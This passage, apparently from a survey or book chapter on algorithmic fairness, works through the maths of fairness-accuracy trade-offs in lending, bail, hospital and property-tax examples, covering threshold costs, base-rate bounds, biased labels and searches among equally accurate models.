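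Consider someone in group A whose chance of repaying is $0.5+s$. Approving this person is right with probability $0.5+s$, and refusing is right with probability $0.5-s$, so the change costs $2s$ in expected accuracy. For a person right at the old threshold, the cost is zero. Adding up the cost for everyone between the old threshold and the new one gives

$$\int_0^t 2s\,ds=t^2.$$

The loss in group B is the same, so overall accuracy also falls by $t^2$.

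| Reduction in the gap | Shift in each threshold | Loss of accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 0.05 | 0.25 points |
| 20 points | 0.10 | 1 point |
| 40 points | 0.20 | 4 points |

Closing four times as much of the gap loses sixteen times as much accuracy. Closing the first percentage point reduces accuracy by 0.0025 points, and closing the fortieth reduces it by about 0.2.

The first reductions in the gap lose little accuracy because the lender starts with the applicants it is least sure about. If fewer applicants are near the threshold, the lender has to move the thresholds further, and with half the density, the same reduction loses twice as much accuracy. The perfect predictor from the earlier lending example is the extreme case, with nobody near the threshold because every applicant's chance is either 0 or 1. Closing its 20-point gap lowers accuracy by 10 points instead of 1, and each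 point closed lowers it by the same amount. Menon and Williamson found the same contrast in an artificial population. The trade-off was a straight line when the features determined the outcome, and a curve when they only made it more or less likely.

The same reasoning applies to profit. At the prices in the earlier example, the lender breaks even on applicants with an 83% chance of repaying, and a loan to someone with an 82% chance loses only $8 on average. The lender's profit fell by $8,000 in that example because the 40 additional loans went to people with only a 50% chance of repaying, and each loan lost $200 on average.

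*Bayes-Optimal Fair Classification with Linear Disparity Constraints via Pre-, In-, and Post-processing* (Zeng, Cheng and Dobriban, 2024) proves a more general version that needs no assumption about density. For a family of fairness measures that includes demographic parity and equal opportunity, closing each further point of the gap adds at least as much loss as closing the previous one, so closing half the gap causes at most half the loss of closing all of it. Applied to Broward County, this implies that halving the gap in jailing rates should raise violent crime by at most 4.5%. If the loss there grows with the square of the reduction, as in the table above, the increase would be a little over 2%.

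Thresholds that minimize the loss in overall accuracy may still put most of that loss on one group. Suppose group A makes up 80% of applicants and group B 20%, again with a density of 1. To close 10 points of the gap, the lender should raise group A's threshold by 0.02 and lower group B's by 0.08. Overall accuracy then falls by 0.16 points, less than with groups of equal size, but accuracy falls by 0.64 points in group B and 0.04 in group A. Group B gets more loans, and a larger share of them go to people who will default.

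All this assumes the lender starts from the best rule and has accurate probabilities. A real model's scores can be wrong, so the lender has to use real outcomes to measure the loss from changing the model's thresholds.

### Limits that follow from base rates alone

Some limits don't require any knowledge of the features. Zhao and Gordon (2019), in *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations*, proved one for demographic parity. If both groups have the same selection rate, their error rates must add up to at least the difference between their base rates:

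$$\text{error}_A+\text{error}_B\ \ge\ |b_A-b_B|.$$

If 60% of a group would repay and the lender approves only 50%, it must wrongly refuse at least 10% of the group. In general, a group's error rate is at least the difference between its selection rate and its base rate. Under demographic parity, both groups have the same selection rate $s$. The distances from $s$ to the two base rates add up to at least the distance between the base rates, so the two groups' error rates must as well.

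For the lender with base rates of 60% and 40%, the two error rates must add up to at least 20 percentage points. At least one group therefore has an error rate of 10% or more. With groups of equal size, overall accuracy can be at most 90%, which the perfect predictor achieves after the lender changes 100 of its decisions to reach parity. If the lender accepts a gap of 5 points, the minimum total falls to 15 points.

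The bound gives the groups equal weight whatever their size, so high overall accuracy can hide a high error rate in a small group. Suppose only 5% of applicants belong to group B. A lender that knew who would repay could approve 60% of each group and make all of its mistakes in group B. The error rate would be 20% in group B but only 1% overall.

An ordinary model's error rates often already add up to more than the bound requires. The ordinary lending model in the earlier example had error rates of 14% and 18%, which add up to 32 points. The bound requires at least 20, so this model might reach parity without losing accuracy.

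Laufer, Raghavan and Barocas (2024), in *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?*, turned this observation into an exact condition. They were interested in a rule of US discrimination law under which a company can be liable if another practice would serve its business equally well with a smaller disparity. They measured a model's utility as its true positive rate minus $\lambda$ times its false positive rate, where $\lambda$ reflects how costly false positives are. Suppose group A has the higher base rate, the groups have $n_A$ and $n_B$ members, and the whole population contains $n_+$ people who would repay and $n_-$ who would default. There is then a threshold

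$$U^*=1-\min\!\left[\frac{n_A}{n_+},\ \lambda\,\frac{n_B}{n_-}\right](b_A-b_B).$$

A rule with no selection-rate gap can match or exceed the current model's utility if and only if that utility is at most $U^*$.

The formula gives the smallest loss needed to bring a perfect predictor to parity. One option is to refuse enough good borrowers in group A, which lowers the true positive rate by $(b_A-b_B)\,n_A/n_+$. The other is to approve enough defaulters in group B, which raises the false positive rate by $(b_A-b_B)\,n_B/n_-$. The minimum in the formula is the smaller of these two losses.

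In the lending example, $n_A$, $n_B$, $n_+$ and $n_-$ are all 500. If both error rates count equally ($\lambda=1$), then $U^*=1-0.2=0.8$. The ordinary model has an overall true positive rate of 82% and a false positive rate of 14%, so its utility is 0.68. The retrained model's utility is 0.72. Both are below 0.8, so in theory each model has an alternative with no gap and no loss of utility. Only a model with utility above 0.8 must have a gap. The smallest possible gap rises steadily from zero at a utility of 0.8 to 10 points at 0.9 and 20 points for a perfect predictor.

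Counting profit instead changes little. With the earlier prices, $\lambda$ is 5, and the lender's most profitable way to reach parity is to refuse good borrowers in group A. The threshold is still 0.8, which corresponds to a profit of $40,000, compared with the $6,000 the ordinary model earned.

Laufer and colleagues conclude that accuracy and parity conflict only at accuracy levels that are often unrealistically high. A company therefore can't defend a disparity just by pointing out that a perfect model would have one too.

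### Why real features can set a much lower limit

The theorem assumes that decisions can follow the true labels, as if the lender could look up who is going to repay, so it doesn't show that the lender could build the fairer model. Laufer and colleagues acknowledge that some of the combinations their theorem allows may be impossible for any reasonable model to achieve, even before considering how hard it is to search for one.

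To see how large the difference can be, suppose the lender has the same 1,000 applicants but knows only their group and whether they have a good or a poor credit record. In both groups, 80% of people with a good record repay, compared with 30% of people with a poor one. Group A has 300 people with a good record and 200 with a poor one, while group B has 100 with a good record and 400 with a poor one. The base rates are still 60% in group A and 40% in group B.

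The most accurate rule approves everyone with a good record. It is 74% accurate and selects 60% of group A and 20% of group B. Its true positive rate is 64% and its false positive rate is 16%, so its utility is 0.48. This is far below 0.8, and by Laufer and colleagues' theorem, an equally good rule with no gap in selection rates exists in principle.

A lender with perfect foresight could satisfy parity with an accuracy of 90%, but this lender can't reach that with these features. To achieve parity with the fewest added mistakes, it has to approve 200 people in group B who have poor records. Of these, 60 will repay and 140 will default, so the lender makes 80 more mistakes than before and its accuracy drops to 66%. Refusing 200 people with good records in group A instead would add 120 mistakes. The unavoidable loss is therefore 8 points of accuracy.

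Here too, even the first gains in fairness reduce accuracy substantially, because nobody's chance of repaying is near 50%. Each additional approval in group B adds the same 0.4 expected mistakes. The lender can't distinguish between the 400 people in group B with poor records, so it has to choose 200 of them at random. Zeng and colleagues show that the best fair rule may need to randomise in this way whenever many people fall exactly on a threshold.

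Wilms and Heitz point out that to calculate the limit for a real lender, an analyst needs to know only how the chances of repaying are distributed in each group. This should be much easier to estimate than a good prediction for every individual. Sharma and colleagues' method also needs only the probabilities and group labels. They tried it on artificial data, on images for which they averaged several labels to get a probability, and on census records. The existing fairness methods they tested all had higher error rates than the estimated minimum at the same level of unfairness, except one that computes a different lower bound, which lies below what any classifier can achieve. Many methods did worse than the Bayes-optimal classifier even at settings where fairness required no loss of accuracy, so part of their loss is unrelated to fairness.

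The accuracy of the estimated minimum depends on the probabilities used to calculate it. For the census records, the probabilities came from logistic regression, a simple statistical model. If that model misses a pattern in the features, a better model could have an error rate below the estimated minimum.

### When inputs are better for one group than the other

For gaps in error rates, the shape of the trade-off depends on what the inputs reveal about each group. In *Algorithm Design*, Liang, Lu and Mu (2021) count one rule as better than another if neither group has a higher error rate, the gap between the groups is no larger, and at least one of these three numbers is smaller. Their fairness-accuracy frontier is the set of results that no other rule improves on in this sense. It therefore includes every result that someone could reasonably prefer, whether they care only about total errors,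 only about equality, or about both.

Suppose a hospital tests for an illness that half the patients in each of two groups have. The test is right for 75% of patients in group A and 67% in group B, whether or not they are ill. Trusting the test is the best rule for both groups, so even group B's best rule gives it a higher error rate than group A, 33% compared with 25%. Liang and colleagues call inputs group-skewed when one group has the lower error rate under both its own best rule and the other group's.

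Inputs are group-balanced when each group does better than the other under its own best rule. Liang and colleagues give the example of a borrower who often changes address. This may be a good sign among people with high incomes, who move for better jobs, and a bad sign among people with low incomes, who move after evictions. Suppose each pattern holds 75% of the time. If a lender that doesn't know incomes treats frequent moves as a good sign, its error rate is 25% for the high-income group and 75% for the low-income group. If it treats them as a bad sign, the two error rates swap.

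The distinction determines whether it can make sense to increase errors in both groups for the sake of equality. With group-balanced inputs it can't, because another rule would always be at least as equal and have fewer errors. With group-skewed inputs, there may be no other way to narrow the gap. If the hospital doesn't know which group a patient belongs to, the only way to equalise errors is to ignore the test completely, which gives both groups an error rate of 50%. Someone who cares enough about equality might accept this, but it would violate the per-group no-harm condition.

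### What happens when group identity is excluded

If the hospital knows each patient's group, it can equalise errors with less damage. It can trust the test for everyone in group B and disregard it for a third of group A, which gives both groups an error rate of 33%. This is far better than 50%, but it is still levelling down, because group A is worse off and group B is no better off. Liang and colleagues proved that this always happens when group identity is an input. Everywhere on the frontier, the worse-served group already has the lowest error rate that the inputs allow, so the only way to narrow the gap further is to make more errors in the other group. To help group B, the hospital would need new information, such as a second test that works better for that group.

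Knowing the group helps more when the inputs are group-balanced. A lender that knows incomes can treat frequent moves as a good sign in one group and a bad sign in the other, which reduces the error rate to 25% in both. If the lender doesn't know incomes, the two groups' error rates always add up to 100%, so every available result is worse.

Liang and colleagues used this contrast to examine whether a regulator should forbid an algorithm to use group identity. In their model, the regulator decides what information a company may use, and can also blur it by adding noise or replacing exact values with ranges. The company then chooses the algorithm with the fewest errors. Provided that each group's best rule would also give the company fewer errors than having no information, they found that:

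- With inputs that are strictly group-balanced, excluding group identity leaves every regulator with worse options, however it weighs fairness against accuracy.
- With other inputs, at least one kind of regulator loses nothing.

The hospital example shows why the second result depends on the regulator's aims. If the regulator cares only about the worse-served group, the exclusion does no harm, because the lowest error rate for group B is 33% with or without it. But the exclusion raises the lowest error rate from 33% to 50% for both groups if the regulator insists on equal errors.

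The regulator benefits because it can use group identity to decide how much to blur the other inputs for each group. The company in the model cares only about accuracy, and giving it more information can widen the gap. These results therefore don't imply that regulators should let companies use group identity as they like.

Excluding group identity can also create a reason to exclude other useful information. In another example from Liang and colleagues, half of each group is qualified, and a test identifies qualified people perfectly in group A but is right only 60% of the time in group B. Using the test lowers the error rate from 50% in both groups to 0% in group A and 40% in group B. Both groups benefit, but a regulator concerned only with the gap between their error rates would ban the test. If the regulator is allowed to use group identity, it can instead add noise to group A's test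 results until both groups have an error rate of 40%, which is better for everyone than a ban.

Liang and colleagues applied this reasoning to university admissions and argued that if the US Supreme Court prohibited affirmative action, some universities would have more reason to stop considering test scores. The court has since ruled out the use of race in admissions, as Liu and Molinari (2024) note in *Inference for an Algorithmic Fairness-Accuracy Frontier*. Whether dropping test scores would now serve a university's aims depends on how well the scores predict success in each group, and Liu and Molinari developed a statistical test for such questions.

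## Finding the causes of a gap that can be removed without loss

Some gaps between groups can be closed without losing accuracy. If a model serves one group badly because it is too simple, or because its training data are scarce or wrong, fixing the fault makes the model both fairer and more accurate. If even the best possible model would have the gap, closing it lowers accuracy. An engineer who imposes a fairness requirement without finding the cause may give up accuracy to close a gap that more data would have closed.

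### Noise, variance and bias

*Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?* (Chen, Johansson and Sontag, 2018) divides each group's error into three parts. For example, suppose a set of applicants look identical to the lender, and 70% of them would repay.

- **Noise** is the error of the best possible prediction. The lender should predict that all these applicants will repay, and it will be wrong about 30% of them. Only new information about the applicants can reduce this.
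- **Variance** is error due to chance in the training data. Suppose the lender trained its model many times, each time on a different sample of past borrowers, and 80% of the resulting models predicted repayment while 20% predicted default. The average error rate would be 0.8 × 30% + 0.2 × 70% = 38%, which is 8 points above the noise.
- **Bias** is error that stays the same from sample to sample, usually because the type of model can't fit the real pattern. If every one of those models predicted default, the error rate would be 70%, or 40 points above the noise. This is a statistical term and has nothing to do with prejudice.

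With $N_g$, $V_g$ and $B_g$ for the three parts in group $g$, the gap in error rates between groups A and B is

$$\big|(N_A-N_B)+(V_A-V_B)+(B_A-B_B)\big|.$$

For yes-or-no predictions, Chen and colleagues weight the terms, because a random change to a wrong prediction makes it right. The formula covers gaps in accuracy, true positive rates and false positive rates, but not the gap in selection rates, which even a perfect predictor can have.

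If bias differs between the groups, the engineer needs a more flexible model. A difference in variance requires more training cases, especially from the group with fewer. A difference in noise requires better features. Chen and colleagues proved that without better features, a model can equalise the groups' errors only by adding bias or variance to the best possible predictions. They argue that most fairness methods do this, and that it makes sense only when the model is already close to the best possible and there is nothing more to measure.

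The differences can cancel out because they can have opposite signs. If a small group is easier to predict but has too few training cases, its low noise may offset its high variance and leave no gap. Collecting more data would then help that group most and open a gap in its favour, although nobody would be worse off.

### Working out which part is responsible

Variance is the easiest part to measure. An engineer can retrain the model on random resamples of the data and count how often its predictions change. Noise and bias are harder because both depend on the best possible prediction, which is normally unknown. *Arbitrariness and Social Prediction* (2023) concludes that researchers often can't estimate either directly.

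Chen and colleagues get around part of this problem with learning curves. They train the model on larger and larger subsets of the data and fit each group's error rate to

$$\alpha_g\, n_g^{-\beta_g}+\delta_g,$$

where $n_g$ is the number of training cases. The first term shrinks as data accumulate, and $\delta_g$ is the error that would remain with unlimited data. If the two groups' curves are heading for the same level, more data will close the gap. If they aren't, the engineer can try a more flexible model. Noise is the same for any two models that use the same features, so a difference between their results has to come from bias or variance.

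They tried this on 32,561 census records, using a random forest (a model that combines many decision trees) to predict who earned more than $50,000 a year. The model missed 44.8% of the high-earning women and 38.8% of the high-earning men. It wrongly classified 11.1% of lower-earning men as high earners, compared with 3.3% of lower-earning women. Increasing the training set from 1,000 to 10,000 people cut the gap in missed high earners by 40%. The fitted curves implied that gaps of about 4 percentage points in missed high earners and 8 in false positives would remain even with unlimited data.

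More data would therefore solve only part of the problem, and noise probably accounts for much of the rest. One method estimated the lowest achievable error rate at 10% to 19% for men and 4% to 7% for women. But such estimates are unreliable. Another method gave a range of 0.1% to 4% for men, which doesn't overlap with the first.

To find out which features might help, Chen and colleagues looked for subgroups with an unusually large gap. Among executives and managers, the model missed 41.2% of high-earning women and 15.7% of high-earning men. In all other occupations, the figures were 54.3% and 46.1%. One possible reason is that salaries among female managers vary more than the other features can explain, in which case more detailed job categories would help.

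The same approach gave different results on other prediction tasks. In a model that predicted deaths in intensive care from the notes of 25,879 patients, White patients made up 71% of the data but did not have the lowest error rate, so group size alone could not explain the differences. Among cancer patients, error rates ranged from 12% to 30% across ethnic groups, which suggests that a hospital might collect more detail about these patients. In a model that predicted book ratings from the text of reviews, the mean squared error was 0.224 for male authors and 0.358 for female authors. The fitted curves suggested that more reviews of books by the less represented gender could remove the gap completely. The researchers projected this from subsets of existing data and did not collect new reviews.

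### Adding better information

Dutta and colleagues show how a difference in noise creates a trade-off, and how a new feature can ease it. In their example, two groups take an exam, and half of each group is qualified. In the privileged group, unqualified people score 0 on average and qualified people score 4. In the other group, the averages are 1 and 4, so the exam separates qualified from unqualified people less well. Scores vary around each average with a standard deviation of 1.

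For each group, the most accurate cut-off is halfway between the average scores of qualified and unqualified people. It correctly classifies 97.7% of the privileged group and 93.3% of the other group, and these are also the groups' true positive rates. To achieve equal opportunity without changing anything for the privileged group, an employer can lower the other group's cut-off from 2.5 to 2. But more unqualified people then pass, and accuracy in that group falls to 90.9%. If the employer adds a second test for this group, on which unqualified people average 1 and qualified people 2, the equal-opportunity rule using both tests is 92.7% accurate for the group, which recovers most of the loss. Dutta and colleagues proved that a new feature separates qualified from unqualified people better only if it carries information about the outcome that the existing features lack.

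Cooper and Abrams object to this remedy because collecting more data about people is often a form of surveillance, and the groups that models serve badly tend to be under more surveillance already. They also point out that disclosing the same fact can be riskier for some people than others, as with gender identity for transgender people. Dutta and colleagues reply that people who apply for a job or seek medical care usually want to be assessed more closely, and that an institution can collect the extra features for everyone. This is a fair answer for applicants who would otherwise be rejected because the institution has too little information about them, but a weaker one for defendants, who have not chosen to be assessed.

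The objection has less force when the information is already public, as was partly the case in Smith and colleagues' 2026 study of property taxes. They had records of 26 million sales between 2018 and 2023, from 2,844 of the 3,007 counties in the United States. Their measure of fairness was regressivity, meaning that owners of cheaper houses pay tax on a larger share of their homes' value. Suppose an assessor values a $100,000 house at $120,000 and a $400,000 house at $360,000. The ratios of assessment to price are 1.2 and 0.9, which average 1.05, but the total assessment is 0.96 of the total price. Dividing 1.05 by 0.96 gives 1.09, and under professional standards, anything above 1.03 is regressive. By a related measure, 98% of counties had regressive assessments.

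Smith and colleagues attribute most of this to poor data and models. An assessor who knows little about a house tends to value it near the local average, which is too high for a cheap house and too low for an expensive one. Missing information therefore causes both the inaccuracy and the unfairness.

They tested the idea by simulating two models for each of 2,059 counties. Both were trained on earlier sales and tested on sales from the most recent year. One model used only three property characteristics, such as floor area and year of construction, and the other used one to twelve more. Adding characteristics significantly changed both accuracy and fairness in 908 counties, and improved both in 907 of them.

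This result is less impressive than it looks, because a model with only three property characteristics is easy to beat. Smith and colleagues acknowledged this and ran a second test that started from the assessments counties actually use. They trained a model to predict sale prices from the existing assessment and the date of sale, then added Census data on the neighbourhood, such as income, education and age. They excluded 17 states that cap increases in assessments, leaving 1,619 counties. Adding the Census data made a significant difference in 238 counties, of which 229 gained on both accuracy and fairness and 9 gained on one at the expense of the other. It made no clear difference in the other 1,381.

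The study shows that existing assessments were far from the fairness-accuracy frontier, and that cheap improvements were available in a minority of counties. Smith and colleagues warn that their findings may not apply to assessors who already work close to the frontier. Under their fairness measure, unlike demographic parity, a perfectly accurate assessment is always perfectly fair. Using the Census data, which did not include race, lowered average assessments in neighbourhoods where more than about 30% of residents were Black. These neighbourhood averages may not reflect what happens to individual Black homeowners.

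More accurate property tax assessments can make the tax less fair. When owners successfully appeal assessments that are too high, the assessments become more accurate. But in Cook County, Illinois, owners of the most expensive fifth of homes appealed four times as often as owners of the cheapest fifth. Correcting mostly the assessments of expensive homes can make the tax more regressive.

Smith and colleagues treat the sale price as a house's true value, although they cite research that found appraisals up to 23% lower in majority-Black neighbourhoods than for comparable homes elsewhere. If prices partly reflect discrimination, a model that predicts them perfectly will reproduce that discrimination.

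### When the recorded outcomes are wrong

Suppose a lender has 500 applicants from each of two identical groups, A and B. In each group, 250 people have a good credit record, and 80% of them would repay. The other 250 have a poor record, and 20% of them would repay. The lender trains its model on the past judgments of loan officers, who judged group A correctly but marked half of the good borrowers in group B as defaulters.

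Of the 250 people in group B with a good record, 200 would repay, but only 100 are labeled as repaying. Because the other 150 appear to be defaulters, the model that best fits the labels refuses all 250, along with everyone else in group B.

Now suppose the lender requires equal opportunity, measured on the same flawed labels. The most accurate model that meets this requirement approves everyone in both groups who has a good record.

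| | Unconstrained model | Equal-opportunity model |
|---|---|---|
| Approved, A / B | 250 / 0 | 250 / 250 |
| True positive rate on recorded labels, A / B | 80% / 0% | 80% / 80% |
| Accuracy on recorded labels | 77.5% | 72.5% |
| Accuracy on true outcomes | 65% | 80% |

The fairer model appears to lose 5 points of accuracy but actually gains 15. If the lender's test data contain the same wrong labels, the worse model will score higher in an ordinary evaluation.

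Requiring equal true positive rates works because the officers' mistakes were unrelated to credit records. Of the people in group B whom the officers marked as good borrowers, 80% have a good record, the same share as in group A. A model that refuses everyone in group B has a true positive rate of zero there, so it would have to refuse everyone in group A as well. That would be very inaccurate on group A's labels, which are correct.

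Blum and Stangl (2019), in *Recovering from Biased Data*, proved when this happens. They assume that the best rule approves the same share of each group and has the same error rate $\eta$ in each, with its errors spread evenly. This implies equal base rates. They also assume unlimited data. If group B makes up a share $r$ of the population and a share $\nu$ of its positive cases have a negative label, then training with an equal-opportunity requirement recovers the best rule when

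$$(1-r)(1-2\eta)+r\big[(1-\eta)(1-2\nu)-\eta\big]>0.$$

In the example, $\eta$ is 0.2 and $\nu$ is 0.5, so the condition holds as long as group B makes up less than three quarters of applicants. Above that share, there is too little correct data to outweigh the wrong labels, and the lender would refuse everyone.

Blum and Stangl also considered data that is missing some of group B's positive cases. They compared equal opportunity with equalized odds and with reweighting, which gives group B's recorded positives more weight in training until their share matches that in group A. The table shows which remedies can recover the best rule. For equal opportunity and equalized odds, "yes" means that they can do so if the outcome is not too noisy and group B is not too large.

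| | Positives missing | Positives mislabelled | Both problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal opportunity | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Equalized odds | Yes | No | No |
| Reweighting | Yes | Yes | No |

The lending example shows why equalized odds fails when labels are wrong. The best rule has an actual false positive rate of 20% in both groups. But when measured on the recorded labels, the rate in group B is 40%, because the rule approves good borrowers whom the officers marked as defaulters. Equalized odds would therefore exclude the best rule.

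Demographic parity does not lead to the best rule when positive cases are missing from the data. If half of each group is qualified but half of group B's qualified members are missing, the best rule selects only a third of group B's remaining cases, so it appears to violate parity. Blum and Stangl say that demographic parity has similar limits when labels are wrong. In the lending example, however, demographic parity would lead to the best rule, because wrong labels do not change how many people have a good credit record.

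Wick and colleagues found that classifiers trained towards demographic parity recovered accuracy lost to wrong labels. In one set of tests, they used Broward County records of defendants scored by COMPAS, a risk assessment tool. They treated recorded reoffending as the true label, selected test cases so that the groups had equal reoffending rates, and added varying amounts of wrong labels. The more wrong labels they added, the larger the fair classifiers' advantage over the unconstrained one, measured against the true labels.

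They then repeated the test without equalising the groups. The fairness requirement now lowered true accuracy when few labels were wrong, and raised it only when many were. So a fairness requirement can be worth having even when the groups really differ, if enough labels are wrong.

*How Far Can Fairness Constraints Help Recover From Biased Data?* (Sharma, 2023) extends Blum and Stangl's result to any data distribution and any type of model. But the proof still assumes that the most accurate classifier of that type is already fair on the true data, which someone who believes in a trade-off would dispute.

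### When the sample does not match the population

A fairness requirement can also correct for one group being underrepresented in the training data, although it may make the problem worse. In *Does enforcing fairness mitigate biases caused by subpopulation shift?*, Maity, Yurochkin and colleagues (2020) studied the case in which only the sizes of the groups differ between the training data and the population, and a model's error rate within each group is the same in both. An earlier version of the paper was titled *There is no trade-off: enforcing fairness can improve accuracy*.

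Suppose an unconstrained model has an error rate of 10% in the larger group and 30% in the smaller one, while a model with equal error rates gets 18% of cases wrong in both. If the larger group makes up 90% of the training data, the unconstrained model looks much better, with an overall error rate of 12%. But if the groups are equally large in the population, its error rate there is 20%, and the fair model wins. The two models break even when the larger group makes up 60% of the population. In general, the break-even share is

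$$\frac{R_0-F_0}{R_0-R_1},$$

where $R_1$ and $R_0$ are the unconstrained model's error rates in the larger and smaller group, and $F_0$ is the fair model's error rate in the smaller group. Above this share, enforcing equal errors lowers overall accuracy.

The fair model can be the best possible one, and not just better than the unconstrained model, only if the best rule for the population satisfies the fairness requirement. Maity and colleagues show that this condition is not always enough. With equalized odds, for instance, the training data can misrepresent the mix of groups among positive cases and among negative cases without harm, but a large error in the overall share of positives may still prevent the model from being the best possible one.

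They tested this on the COMPAS data with four groups defined by sex and race. On test data with equal numbers from each group, a classifier trained for equalized odds was 65.2% accurate and the baseline 63.4%. On test data with the original mix, the fair classifier was 66.0% accurate and the baseline 66.8%. Which classifier is more accurate therefore depends on the mix of groups where it is used. They chose the equal mix for the experiment, and a court that sees the original mix would get slightly more accurate predictions from the baseline.

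An engineer who knows the real proportions can weight each group correctly in training. *Fix Representation (Optimally) Before Fairness* (2026) argues for doing this first, because enforcing fairness may appear to improve accuracy when it is only correcting the proportions indirectly. A comparison that skips this step can lead to the wrong conclusion about whether fairness helps or hurts.

The correction can also go too far. Wick and colleagues removed positive cases of one group from the training data and found that two of their fair classifiers became unfair to the other group, because they had equalised selection rates in the skewed sample, which made the rates unequal in the population. A third method equalised the rates on a representative set of unlabelled cases. It stayed close to parity and was more accurate than the unconstrained model, even when scored on labels that were partly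 wrong. A lender may well have such a set, since it has the files of everyone who applied, including those it refused.

### Whether the data can confirm the bias

For Cooper and Abrams, results like these undermine the usual framing of the problem. If past discrimination shaped the labels, then accuracy partly measures agreement with that discrimination, and a trade-off between fairness and accuracy is really one between fairness and unfairness. They note that many papers justify fair models by saying the labels are biased, then use the same labels to measure how much accuracy those models lose. They also object to the phrase "cost of fairness" because it puts the burden of justification on fairness, when "cost of accuracy" would be equally reasonable.

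Cooper and Abrams's criticism is strong where there is evidence that the labels are wrong, but it does not show that every measured trade-off is an illusion. For example, the proof that fairness constraints lower the utility of an optimal bail rule does not depend on biased labels. Cooper and Abrams are also sceptical of one common explanation for the trade-off, that the features describe disadvantaged groups less reliably, because the papers that offer it rarely support it with data.

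The results in favour of fairness have a similar weakness, because each assumes a particular kind of bias. Dutta and colleagues, for example, describe ideal data on which the fair classifier is also the most accurate. In the exam case, unqualified people in the disadvantaged group would score 0 on average instead of 1. Nothing in the actual scores shows that a fair exam would produce this, and they acknowledge that other ideal distributions would fit too. They also assume that the labels are correct, so their result can't support the claim that labels are biased. Wick and colleagues leave it to the practitioner to judge whether their assumptions apply.

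In the lending example, the lender can't tell from the records alone whether the loan officers were biased. According to the records, 40% of people in group B with a good credit record would repay, compared with 80% in group A. The records would be exactly the same whether the officers were biased or were right that group B repaid less often. The fair model gains 15 points of accuracy in the first case and loses 5 points in the second.

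Matching base rates also don't show that the labels are correct. In an example adapted from Blum and Stangl, a group of 400 people has 100 qualified members, the same share as the other group. Two thirds of the unqualified members are missing from the data, and half of the qualified members are labeled unqualified. The data then contain 200 people, 50 of whom have a positive label, so the group's base rate is still 25% despite the errors.

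Settling the question takes evidence from outside the training data. In the hospital case, researchers could see that cost was a poor stand-in for need because they also had records of patients' illnesses. Blum and Stangl point to alleged crimes for which arrest rates differ greatly between groups that offend at similar rates. A lender can get such evidence by approving 100 randomly chosen applicants from group B who have good credit records but whom the model would refuse. About 80 will repay if the officers were biased, and about 40 if the officers were right.

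## Searching among equally accurate models for a fairer one

An engineer can sometimes get a fairer model without better data by training many models and keeping the fairest of those that are accurate enough. This is possible because, for most prediction tasks, many models are about equally accurate but make different decisions about individuals. Researchers call this model multiplicity. How much fairness improves depends on how much those models differ and how the engineer searches for them.

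### Two models with the same accuracy

Black, Koepke and colleagues (2024), in *The Legal Duty to Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms*, illustrate multiplicity with two credit models that are both 80% accurate but have very different selection rates for men and women. In a similar example with invented figures, five men and five women apply for a loan, and three of each would repay.

| | Model 1 | Model 2 |
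|---|---|---|
| Men who would repay, approved | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Men who would default, approved | 2 of 2 | 0 of 2 |
| Women who would repay, approved | 3 of 3 | 2 of 3 |
| Women who would default, approved | 0 of 2 | 1 of 2 |
| Accuracy | 80% | 80% |
| Selection rate, men / women | 100% / 60% | 60% / 60% |

Each model makes two mistakes, but about different people. Model 1 has a selection-rate gap of 40 percentage points and Model 2 has none. Their decisions differ for four of the ten applicants, including a woman who would repay but gets a loan only under Model 1.

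If a lender predicts whether each of ten applicants will repay, there are 45 ways to be wrong about exactly two of them, so 45 different sets of decisions have an accuracy of 80%. With 1,000 applicants, the number of sets with that accuracy is astronomical, but the lender could use most of them only if it knew in advance who would repay.

The more accurate the models are, the less a search can improve fairness. If two models each have an error rate of $e$, they can disagree about at most $2e$ of applicants, which happens when they are never wrong about the same person. With two groups of equal size, the models' selection-rate gaps can then differ by at most $4e$. This limit is 80 percentage points for models that are 80% accurate, but only 4 for models that are 99% accurate. Black and colleagues acknowledge this limit, but note that many models in areas covered by civil rights law have high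 error rates.

### Retraining and keeping the fairest model

The easiest way to search is to train the same type of model repeatedly, changing only something arbitrary each time. This can be the random sample of training data or the random seed, a number that determines the random choices made during training.

Laufer and colleagues tested this on the Adult dataset, the same census records that Chen and colleagues used to predict high incomes. The models used only marital status, working hours, education and type of employer, and the protected groups were men and women. The researchers trained 10,000 versions of each model and simulated a company that tries 100 of them. The company picks the version with the smallest selection-rate gap on one set of held-out records, and the researchers then test that version on another set to see how well it does on new people. They repeated the simulation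 2,000 times.

The table compares the chosen version with the average of the 100 versions. Utility is again the true positive rate minus a multiple of the false positive rate. Both columns are in percentage points.

| Model | What changed between versions | Selection-rate gap | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | Training sample | −4.5 | −1.1 (not significant) |
| Logistic regression | Training sample | −1.7 | −1.9 |
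| Random forest | Training sample | −1.0 | +1.2 |
| Random forest | Random seed | −0.6 | +1.3 |

The random forests became slightly fairer without losing utility. Fairness improved more for single decision trees, probably because they change more from one sample to the next than a random forest, which averages many trees. Logistic regression lost utility, which is unsurprising because the search ignored utility. A company could avoid this by discarding inaccurate versions before looking for the fairest one.

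The gains also depend on having enough data to recognise a fairer model. On German Credit, a dataset of only 1,000 people where the gap was already small, the search produced no significant improvement. The chosen model's advantage is partly due to chance in the records used to choose it. Among the resampled random forests, the version that looked fairest when the company chose it was also the fairest on new people only 37% of the time on the Adult data and less than 2% of the time on German Credit. A company therefore has to measure the improvement on data it didn't use to choose the model, and should expect it to be smaller there.

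Hays, Laufer and colleagues (2025) ran a larger experiment in *Statistical Guarantees in the Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms*. Their models predicted income in the Adult data, whether people in Alabama had a job, and whether mortgage applications in New York led to a loan. They compared applicants recorded as White with everyone else. The gap in selection rates was often about 20 percentage points larger in the least fair model than in the fairest, while accuracy usually differed by less than five points. The main exception was random forests on the mortgage data, where choosing the fairest model could lower accuracy by about five points.

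A company would probably gain less than 20 points, because that figure compares the two extremes among many thousands of models, and a company's current model is more likely to be in the middle. The models were also trained on samples of at most 3,000 people. Lenders often have hundreds of thousands of records or more, and Hays and colleagues expect retraining to change a model less with that much data.

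They also developed a rule for when to stop. After $t$ models, the chance that the next one will have a smaller measured gap than the best so far is at most

$$1-\left(\frac{t-1}{\alpha}+1\right)^{-1/(t-1)}.$$

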